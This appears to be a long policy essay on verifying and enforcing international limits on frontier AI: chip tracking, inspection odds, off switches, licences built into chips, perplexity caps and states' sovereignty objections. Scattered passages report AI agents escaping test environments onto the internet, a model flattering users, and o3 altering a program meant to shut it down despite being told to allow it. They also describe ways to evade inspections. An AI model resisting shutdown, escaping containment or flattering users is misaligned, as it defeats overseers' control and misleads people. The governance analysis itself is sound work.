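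Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and production would stop at any plant they could not track. States outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy the chips or the machines that make them.

Verification inside declared facilities would be continuous. Inspectors would initially have ongoing physical access, supported by cameras, power and network measurements, and repeat runs of declared work. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Slower connections between chips could also hinder training more than inference, because training currently needs much more data traffic. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

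For suspected hidden sites, the draft provides for challenge inspections. The host state would have to grant access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would first need the consensus of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, is stronger because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its own council votes against it. The draft partly compensates by letting the two countries gather their own intelligence on each other.

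In Abbott and Snidal's notation, the draft is roughly {O,P,d}. Its duties are binding and mostly precise, and a technical body would run the system, but both leading powers could veto that body's decisions. The system would be extremely intrusive, at a time when states are reluctant to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist. In 2025 they thought the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that delay would weaken it.

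### How long a cheat would need

Suppose a state hides 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100. Chips in a training run spend some time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. This is the state's breakout time, the time it needs to reach the forbidden capability after it starts to cheat.

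Suppose inspectors search for such sites every quarter and each search has an independent 50% chance of finding this one. Three searches fall within the 289 days. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance of detection is 87.5%.

Better algorithms would lower the chance of detection even if the state bought no more chips. If they cut the necessary compute to a third, the run would take about 96 days. Usually only one search would happen in that time, and the chance of detection would drop to 50%. After another threefold improvement, the run would often start and finish between two searches.

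| Compute needed | Length of the run | Searches during the run | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 289 days | 3 | 87.5% |
| One third as much | 96 days | 1 | 50% |
| One ninth as much | 32 days | Usually none | About 18% |

The last figure assumes the state starts at a random time. If it knew the inspectors' timetable, it could start just after a search and face no risk. Inspectors could respond by searching more often and at unpredictable times. To restore the 87.5% chance for a 96-day run, they would need to search about every 32 days.

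The 50% figure is only illustrative, and treating the searches as independent probably overstates the chance of detection. A disguise that fools the inspectors once will probably fool them again, so three searches may be little better than one.

At this speed, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the superintelligence draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, yet a site of that size is probably too small for satellites to recognise. The draft's 16-chip limit would make such a run impractical for anyone who obeyed it, since 16 H100s would need about two years even under favourable conditions. But detecting chips that a government had hidden would depend heavily on sales records and informants.

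### When detection deters

Finding a violation does not by itself give a state a reason to comply. A state that weighs only costs and benefits will refrain from cheating if the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how people who favour racing for artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, see the contest between two powers. In their view, each power gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A state that secretly breaks an agreement to hold back therefore raises its score from 3 to 4.

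Suppose the only penalty for cheating is that the other side finds out and starts racing too. A side that cheats and is caught then drops from 4 points to 2, so the penalty is 2. With an 87.5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 1.75, which exceeds the gain of 1 from cheating. At 50% the two are equal, so the agreement no longer deters cheating. At 18% the expected penalty is only about 0.35, and cheating is the better choice. The points only rank the outcomes, so the real break-even point could be higher or lower. But the example shows how a single improvement in algorithms could make an effective agreement ineffective even if the inspectors work exactly as before.

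Inspectors must also detect a violation early enough for other states to respond. If they find the site at their first search during the 289-day run, other states have at least 198 days before the run ends. With the 96-day run, other states might have less than a week. Even a severe penalty may not deter a government that expects to have a decisive new technology before anyone can impose the penalty.

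Much of the literature explains how to detect violations but not how to respond to them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they do not specify what response would deter a violation. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including sanctions, export controls, resumed development and attacks on data centres, and hope that nobody would need to use them. If the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest requesting clarification first, then moving to closer inspections or temporary pauses.

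The superintelligence draft goes further by letting its council demand extra monitoring, order a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or destroy equipment, in some cases by military force. This threat might be believable against a small state but is much less so against a nuclear power, and it adds nothing to deterrence if nobody expects it to be carried out.

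The gain from cheating can also change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the racing view partly because a race would raise the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. If leaders believed this, they would have less to gain from a secret project, and weaker verification might be enough to deter them. But if they expected the winner to dominate the world, almost no penalty would deter them.

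### What counting chips misses

Training compute is a convenient but rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. A fixed ceiling on compute therefore permits more capable models every year. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone reduced the necessary compute about sevenfold.

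Compute limits also do little to constrain models that already exist. Someone who obtains the weights of a powerful model can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, and can improve it with modest further training. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use out of their scheme, partly to avoid monitoring ordinary computers, but admit that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

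Inference creates another problem if models can do AI research, because a data centre that only runs models could help build a better one. Scher and colleagues thought that the systems of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Less than a year later, AI companies were asking for tools to pace automated AI development, so a new agreement could not safely rely on that judgement.

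The simplest response is to lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. This keeps the rule aimed at roughly the same capability, but it extends the rule to smaller and smaller sites, which are the hardest for inspectors to detect, and would eventually extend it to consumer computers.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, along with research into faster AI chips and training methods that evade monitoring. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, which makes this oversight more feasible. Still, a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method and would leave much less evidence than a data centre does. The restrictions would also block some useful science and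 give governments new powers over researchers.

A verifier could also test models for dangerous capabilities, and confidential computing could let it run agreed tests without seeing the weights. This would target the danger more directly than a FLOP limit, but it works only on models the verifier knows about, and current tests may miss dangerous abilities. Baker and colleagues stress that even perfect verification of a technical rule cannot show that the rule makes anyone safer.

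Baker and colleagues defend counting chips on more modest grounds. They argue that verification could let governments watch the most advanced models and prepare defences before others can build equally capable ones cheaply. They doubt that any agreement could permanently prevent people from reaching a given capability.

How much time this would gain depends on how fast algorithms improve. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, and satellites would probably miss the site. Ansari cites an estimate that reliable on-chip mechanisms would take at least five and a half years to develop and deploy widely. By then the same job would need about 24 chips.

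## Shared mechanisms for pausing or shutting down AI

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run can only report it. Stopping the run requires a separate mechanism. Governments that want to stop AI together must agree beforehand on what they will stop, who may order it, and how the machines will be shut off. It also helps to specify the kind of shutdown, because some kinds are easy and one becomes impossible after a certain point.

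### Four kinds of shutdown

The smallest kind of shutdown is stopping a running system, such as a misbehaving agent. Its operator can end the program, revoke its passwords, disconnect the network or cut the power. This works if the operator notices in time and knows where every copy is running. In September 2026, OpenAI needed two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached the internet from a training environment, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026).

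Withdrawing a deployed model means ending the public's access to it. If only the developer holds the weights, it can switch the model off on its own servers and return users to an older version. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered its users too much.

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can fully shut it down, so any effort to preserve that option has to come before the weights get out. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta sent takedown notices, but the copies kept circulating. Governments can press websites to remove such files and cloud companies to refuse to run them, which makes a model harder to find and to use on a large scale. But a person with a copy can still run it offline, where nobody can shut it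 down remotely.

Pausing a training run is technically easy. Hardware fails often during long runs, so developers regularly save copies of the partly trained model and can resume from the latest one with little work lost. The main drawbacks are idle chips and lost time. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI stopped training in September 2026 after its agents again escaped a test environment. The company later said the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

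The largest kind of shutdown is a halt to a whole class of AI development, such as every training run above a certain size. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes such a halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to start one on demand. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence, and they want a halt that might last decades. They argue that even people who don't want a halt should want the Off Switch, since it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

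That is reasonable, but governments cannot stop all large training runs unless they already know where most AI chips are. A government would therefore have to accept much of the monitoring before anyone had decided to halt anything. It might also suspect that building the capacity to halt training would make a halt more likely.

### From trigger to restart

*Coordinated Pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) describes how AI companies could pause jointly. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers pause related work once notified. The developers then study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds. States attempting a joint pause would have more to settle at each step.

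The trigger is the condition that starts the process. It could be an event, such as the theft of model weights, which is easy to recognise but may come too late. A measured quantity, such as training compute, gives earlier warning but may stop harmless work.

Somebody must then produce evidence that the condition has been met, and most of that evidence belongs to the developer. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, but redacted from the published version more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign government using such a report to decide whether to pause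 its own companies would be relying on an American organisation's interpretation of evidence that the government could not see.

More regular access for outside evaluators would help. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes that they track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. A rival state would still need its own reasons to trust the evaluators.

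The decision to pause depends heavily on whether danger or safety must be proved. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe both positions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Luca Righetti expects policymakers to need proof of danger and wants tests persuasive enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers prove safety, although they concede that nobody can yet do this fully. When the evidence is ambiguous, which will be common, work would continue under Righetti's approach but stop under Miotti and Wasil's.

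Carrying out a pause or shutdown mostly means ordering a company to act. Its engineers save the model, end the training run and disconnect the machines. They also need to secure the saved weights, because a thief could use them to continue the training elsewhere. Inspectors then confirm that the chips are idle or doing permitted work, using the same methods as for any other limit.

Drafters of an agreement to pause AI can easily neglect the terms for restarting. OpenAI strengthened its test security after the Hugging Face break-in, but Kahn reported that the upgrades proved insufficient. An independent test of the repair would therefore be a better condition for resuming than a developer's word that it has fixed the problem. States also need to know what would end a pause before they agree to start one, or they may reasonably fear that it will never end.

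### Who may order a stop

States could divide the authority in three ways.

| | Each state acts at home | An international body gives the order | Chips need several parties' consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | A national authority, under a common rule | A council or agency | The holders of the digital keys |
| **Who carries it out** | The same national authority | The state concerned | The chips |
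| **Speed** | Hours, if national law allows it | Probably days | Depends on how long each licence lasts |
| **Main weakness** | A state may read the rule in its own favour | A powerful state may block or ignore the order | An error, hack or abuse affects many chips at once |

Aviation is an example of states acting through their own national regulators. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day, the European Union the day after that and the United States on 13 March. American regulators cleared it to fly again in November 2020 and European regulators in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume flying it until January 2023. The regulators grounded the aircraft quickly, but they did not act jointly, either then or when returning it to service. Each could also keep foreign aircraft out of its own airspace, whereas no regulator has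 comparable power over an AI model being trained abroad.

An international body could order everyone to pause or shut down AI, but states have rarely given such bodies that much authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model in AI proposals, cannot order a state to close a reactor. If a state violates its safeguards obligations, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where five states have a veto. The 2025 superintelligence draft has a similar weakness, since the United States and China could each block its council's decisions.

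Without any agreed mechanism, a state that fears a rival's project might try to stop it by sabotage. Barnett and Scher examine a world in which this threat keeps AI development slow. They doubt such a world would be stable, because each state would have to be able to see what its rivals are building and damage it. They judge that the risk of war would be high, whereas it would be low under an agreed off switch.

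### Licences built into chips

Under the third arrangement, the state that owns the chips would no longer decide whether to comply with a pause or shutdown. Each AI chip would have a unique identity and would run only with a valid licence, a digitally signed message permitting a set amount of time or computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance and slows or stops when the allowance runs out. Refusing to renew the licence is enough, so nobody has to send a stop command. Engineers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no permanent connection to the licence issuer.

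Several governments could share control of the chip if it required a signature from each of them. If it needed both an American and a Chinese signature, either government could stop the chip by withholding its own.

The length of the licence determines how quickly a shutdown takes effect. Suppose licences last 30 days and expire at evenly spread times. If the governments stopped renewing them, half the chips would still be working 15 days later. That might suit a planned pause but would be too slow to stop an agent that had just escaped. One-hour licences would stop the chips sooner, but they would need almost constant renewal, and a fault at the issuer could shut down data centres around the world.

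The technology is at the design stage for AI, and no government is known to require it. In 2024 James Petrie published a design for a minimal version that manufacturers could install on some existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year. Public documents suggested that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features. The design is vulnerable to physical attack, although an attacker would have to repeat the attack on thousands of chips. A more secure version would need new hardware, and replacing the chips already in use would take years.

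Commercial experience with restricting how chips are used is not very encouraging. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that detected and slowed cryptocurrency mining, so that more would go to gamers. Within weeks the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners had a program that bypassed the limit entirely.

Buyers may also refuse such chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. Shared keys would address the complaint that America alone controls the switch, but only if Chinese engineers could satisfy themselves that the chips had no second, hidden switch.

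Such a device has a precedent. Around 1960, Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that would launch only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. But the two states were close allies, and the warheads belonged to the United States.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty, based on a review of proposals published since 2023, that would let governments pause AI development without needing new hardware. Most of the reviewed proposals start with a limit on training compute, but the suggested limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Several add a higher limit, above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. One, by Tolga Bilge, prohibits anything above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

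The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would also set a compute threshold, but crossing it would bring rigorous oversight instead of a ban. Developers above the threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. States would commit to accepting a pause in that case, without having to agree now that one is necessary.

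The audits are meant to complement one another. A model audit tests what the system can do, but no set of tests anticipates every way a model could cause harm. The British institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A security audit addresses the risk that someone steals a model's weights and removes its safeguards. Governance auditors would review emergency procedures and perhaps interview staff about their attitudes to safety, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. A developer could combine the findings in a safety case, a structured argument that its risks stay below a set limit.

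Compute is a first filter here, so an imperfect threshold does less damage than it would in a treaty that banned everything above it. Miotti and Wasil suggest reviewing the threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest reviewing it as often as every couple of months.

The institutes' authority is a harder problem, since their present network has no power over its members and does not include China. Scholefield and colleagues also note that an institute may get the deepest access and security clearance only for models developed in its own country, so they expect institutes to recognise each other's results. In practice, the American institute would judge American companies on everyone's behalf, which is close to letting each state oversee its own companies. A state would give up little by joining while it believed its models were safe, but would be most tempted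 to resist when an audit went against its leading company.

The superintelligence draft instead forbids large training runs from the outset, without waiting for an audit. The conditional treaty requires much less of states at the start and is more politically plausible, but it relies far more on tests that do not yet work well.

### Perplexity as a trigger

Compute is a poor long-term trigger, partly because algorithms keep improving. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might miss progress from newer methods such as longer reasoning when a model is used.

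In November 2026 OpenAI suggested measuring what pretraining produces instead of what goes into it. As a pretrained model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and better models score lower on both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

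*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores and argued for perplexity as a shared measure. It proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone towards this was a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be.

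Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

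Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

One is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, states that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

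OpenAI's data support this objection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although the models are almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have barely slowed OpenAI in that time. Pretraining has improved sharply since then, so a limit might restrain developers more now. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using open-weight reasoning models, that capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about 52% as fast as it does at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, which is far from certain, a limit would at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

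Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the absurd example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would need to read training code and data to find subtler ones.

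Companies' scores are hard to compare even when they report them honestly. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 400, so their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make its models look closer to any fixed limit. An easy solution is to divide by characters instead, which gives both models 0.2. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also easily build a shared test set.

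Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models develop unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and according to 凤凰网科技 it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

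These measures relate more directly to the danger but are easier to dispute. The title of METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Larsen and colleagues still consider a perplexity cap worth having, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, since companies could amend the cap later.

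Perplexity would also be harder to verify in an agreement between states, because inspectors can count chips without seeing a model but would need access to the model to measure its loss. It would work better as one of several triggers for an investigation than as the sole basis for deciding whether everyone stops. Both companies' proposals concern limits that developers would adopt, and neither would give a government power over a foreign laboratory.

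### How a shared switch could fail

False alarms would be common if dangerous models were rare. Suppose a test flags 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and 20 models out of 1,000 are dangerous. The test would flag 19 dangerous models and 49 safe ones, so 72% of the alarms would be false. A short pause could allow time for a second, independent test before a longer one. Requiring both tests to flag a model, if they were equally good, would leave about 18 dangerous models and two or three safe ones flagged, but would miss two dangerous models instead of one. Real tests share weaknesses, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

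Political abuse is harder to prevent, especially with only two key holders. If either government can stop the chips alone, it can use that power to hurt the other's economy, but if both must agree, the government whose project is the problem can refuse. Adding key holders would help, for example by letting any three of five states order a stop, but Washington and Beijing seem unlikely to give three other governments that power. They might more readily accept a rule that every pause lapses after a few weeks unless the parties renew it.

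Someone could also attack the switch. A hacker with the signing keys could keep forbidden chips running or shut down permitted ones. Splitting the keys among several holders and keeping them offline would reduce this risk. AI systems may also interfere with a shutdown. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered a program that was meant to shut it down, even after being told to allow it. The obvious defence is a control that the model cannot reach through software, such as a person who can cut the power.

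One party might continue in secret while the others stop, and inspections are the main remedy. Larsen and colleagues warn that if a limit covers only training, companies will keep discovering better algorithms that they aren't allowed to use. These would create a temptation to break the limit, and spies could steal them. When the limit ends, or someone breaks it, capability could jump back towards the old trend. Larsen's group would also limit research on pretraining algorithms, though that would be much harder to check. Lifting the limit in small steps would reduce the jump without the need to police research.

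Finally, a shutdown could harm people who rely on AI. Pausing training should usually come first because it interrupts no existing service. Withdrawing a model is riskier if hospitals or payment systems depend on it. Governments could require such users to keep an older model or a manual procedure ready, and could withdraw the dangerous model from less essential uses first. A switch that turns off whole chips is the least selective option, because the same chips may be used to train one model and run another for a hospital.

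### Has any state accepted a joint power to stop AI?

No state appears to share with other states the power to halt AI development on its territory. The US–China incident channel creates no such shared power, and the Council of Europe's convention calls only for each party to consider whether to impose bans itself.

The members of the European Union have come closest to a shared mechanism for pausing or shutting down AI. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. Twenty-seven governments have thus accepted a common authority that can take a model off all their markets at once. But the Commission's power covers only the European market, so it could not order a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to stop a training run. A recall also would not remove weights that people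 had already downloaded.

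## Why sovereignty concerns block binding measures

The European Union's members could give the Commission power over AI models because they had already given it power over competition and trade. When governments outside Europe resist binding AI rules, they often appeal to sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs without outside interference. This objection can refer to several different losses, and a negotiator who wants to reduce them has to know which one a government has in mind.

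### What a state gives up

A state that accepts a binding ceiling on training compute gives up the final decision on how large a model to build, at least until it leaves the treaty. It loses more control if somebody else applies the rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty that would relax its limits once a council of experts judged this safe. A government might worry more than the council about unemployment and less about rogue AI, and would then have to follow a judgement it did not share. Finke expects this to put states off joining.

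A state can also lose secrets. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may learn who uses them and how guards protect the building. The most serious loss would be model weights, because a rival who copies them has the model. Government secrets are also at risk, since armed forces and intelligence agencies use commercial models.

A state that accepts binding measures also gives up exclusive authority over its firms and citizens. Normally only a state's own officials may enter a company's premises, demand its records or question its staff. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it agreed to let international inspectors into private chemical plants. But the Senate insisted that no samples leave the country for analysis, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

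Measures differ in which of these losses they impose. The ratings below are rough.

| Measure | Final decision | Secrets | Authority over firms and citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessments and summits | Kept | Almost none exposed | Kept |
| Legal duty to report serious incidents | Lost only on whether to stay silent | Some exposed | Mostly kept, if companies report to their own government |
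| Compute ceiling that each state polices itself | Lost on the size of models | Almost none exposed | Kept |
| Inspectors in data centres | Kept, apart from the duty to admit them | Many exposed | Shared with foreigners |
| Confidential technical checks | Kept, apart from the duty to allow them | Fewer exposed, if the equipment works | Partly shared |
| International power to order a pause | Lost on whether to stop | Depends on the evidence required | Shared, even if the state carries out the order |
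| Chips that need several states' keys | Lost on whether the chips run | Few exposed | Shared over everyone who uses the chips |

### Competition and distrust

Governments have two other reasons to refuse binding measures: they want to stay ahead in AI, and they fear that a rival will sign and then cheat. Officials often describe both as sovereignty concerns.

Objecting to how a compute limit would be verified is different from objecting to the limit itself. If engineers invented a perfect check that revealed only whether a state was obeying the limit, and no foreigner had to operate it, a government that had worried about secrets or foreign inspectors, or had merely distrusted its rival, would have no further objection. A government that wanted to stay ahead would still refuse.

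Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes a similar distinction. Adversaries must first want a deal, but experts usually focus on how each side can prove that it is complying without helping the other's spies.

Leaders can be very reluctant to give up an advantage. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, recall that President Truman insisted the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had made a strong case that it soon would. They suspect that states would accept AI limits most readily before any country had pulled far ahead. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, a lead worth keeping but one the United States could lose.

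### The American position

The United States has said several times in 2026 that it opposes global AI rules. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global governance framework and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He defined this as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. This is an unusual meaning of sovereignty because it concerns what a country can invent, and a country could have that ability while obeying an international treaty.

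At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle a technology he called bigger than the industrial revolution, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He said the United States would watch AI through its own Department of Justice. On 19 November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

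Trump's word "globalist" expresses an objection to outside authority, and supervision by the Justice Department is consistent with that objection. Most of the reasons he gives, however, concern growth and leadership. Hürriyet Daily News reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China. *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (Datoc, 2026) reports that he used the UN speech to promise that America would keep racing to become the undisputed leader. This administration might therefore still reject a treaty that protected US secrets and brought in no foreign officials. It found the incident channel with China acceptable, but that channel sets no limits and gives no foreign officials access.

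### The sovereignty clause in the G20 texts

The American view also appears in a multilateral text. Ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026 and endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*. Most of the principles concern research funding, quick permits and light regulation. In the preamble, the ministers urge each government to write its own rules and to "preserve national sovereignty" in this field, though they leave room for talks with other countries. The text describes international cooperation and technology partnerships as voluntary.

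In an accompanying statement, the G20 ministers repeated the clause and said that they aimed to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks".

A milder version appeared a year earlier, under South Africa's presidency. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from an AI task force that met in Cape Town on 30 September 2025, affirmed that "jurisdictions are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI". It qualified that right by acknowledging the need for global cooperation and requiring states to act in accordance with international law.

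In 2025, national regulation was a right that states held alongside a need to cooperate. By 2026, ministers recommended national regulation and were willing to allow international discussion. The comparison has limits because the Cape Town text is a chair's account of a meeting, while the Chapel Hill text is a set of principles that ministers supported. Neither is legally binding, so the clause does not prevent any member from signing an AI treaty, but it gives a government that dislikes a proposed treaty an agreed phrase to cite.

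### China's position

China has spoken far more favorably of international rules than the United States has. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July 2026, and urged coordination with the United States on security risks in Shenzhen. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts Xi's stance with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is".

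Chinese officials defend sovereignty as firmly as American ones do. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. The initiative also calls for respect for national sovereignty, says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI whatever their political system, and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs.

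These positions are compatible because China would give up fairly little by accepting rules made through the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council and many allies among developing countries in the General Assembly. It would have much less influence in a body that Western governments had designed.

China's general calls for shared rules leave open the harder question of whether it would admit inspectors. Its record in arms control is mixed. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But during the 1996 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, China wanted each on-site inspection to require approval from two-thirds of the treaty's executive council. Negotiators settled on 30 of the 51 members, more than a simple majority. In 2020 China declined to join talks between the United States and Russia on limiting nuclear weapons, citing its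 much smaller arsenal.

This record suggests that China might accept inspections that applied to everyone and that a rival could not easily trigger. It gives little reason to think China would accept the frequent, intrusive visits to data centres that a strict compute limit would need. Beijing's complaint about a possible remote shutdown function in Nvidia's chips also suggests that it would be very suspicious of any foreign device inside its data centres.

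### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier laboratory to expose to outside oversight. In September 2026, twenty states, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI. The United States did not join them (Hallas, 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*). The next day, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, used his UN speech to call for regulation of AI and large technology companies.

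Such countries stand to gain more than they would give up. Inspectors would spend most of their time elsewhere, and the rules would restrain foreign companies that these governments cannot effectively regulate alone.

Developing countries also worry that they will depend permanently on other countries' AI. The G20 task force that met in Cape Town encouraged "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities" and wanted developing countries to participate meaningfully in global governance. A treaty that restricted advanced chips to a few approved countries would conflict with both aims. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a non-proliferation regime for AI, in which the leading powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading, could split the world into haves and have-nots. They suggest guaranteeing other countries access to the economic benefits, as the nuclear non-proliferation regime promises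 help with civilian nuclear energy.

Support from these states would make a treaty more legitimate, and they could refuse to host laboratories that tried to escape it. But the most important restraint has to come from the United States and China.

### When inspection helps the other side attack

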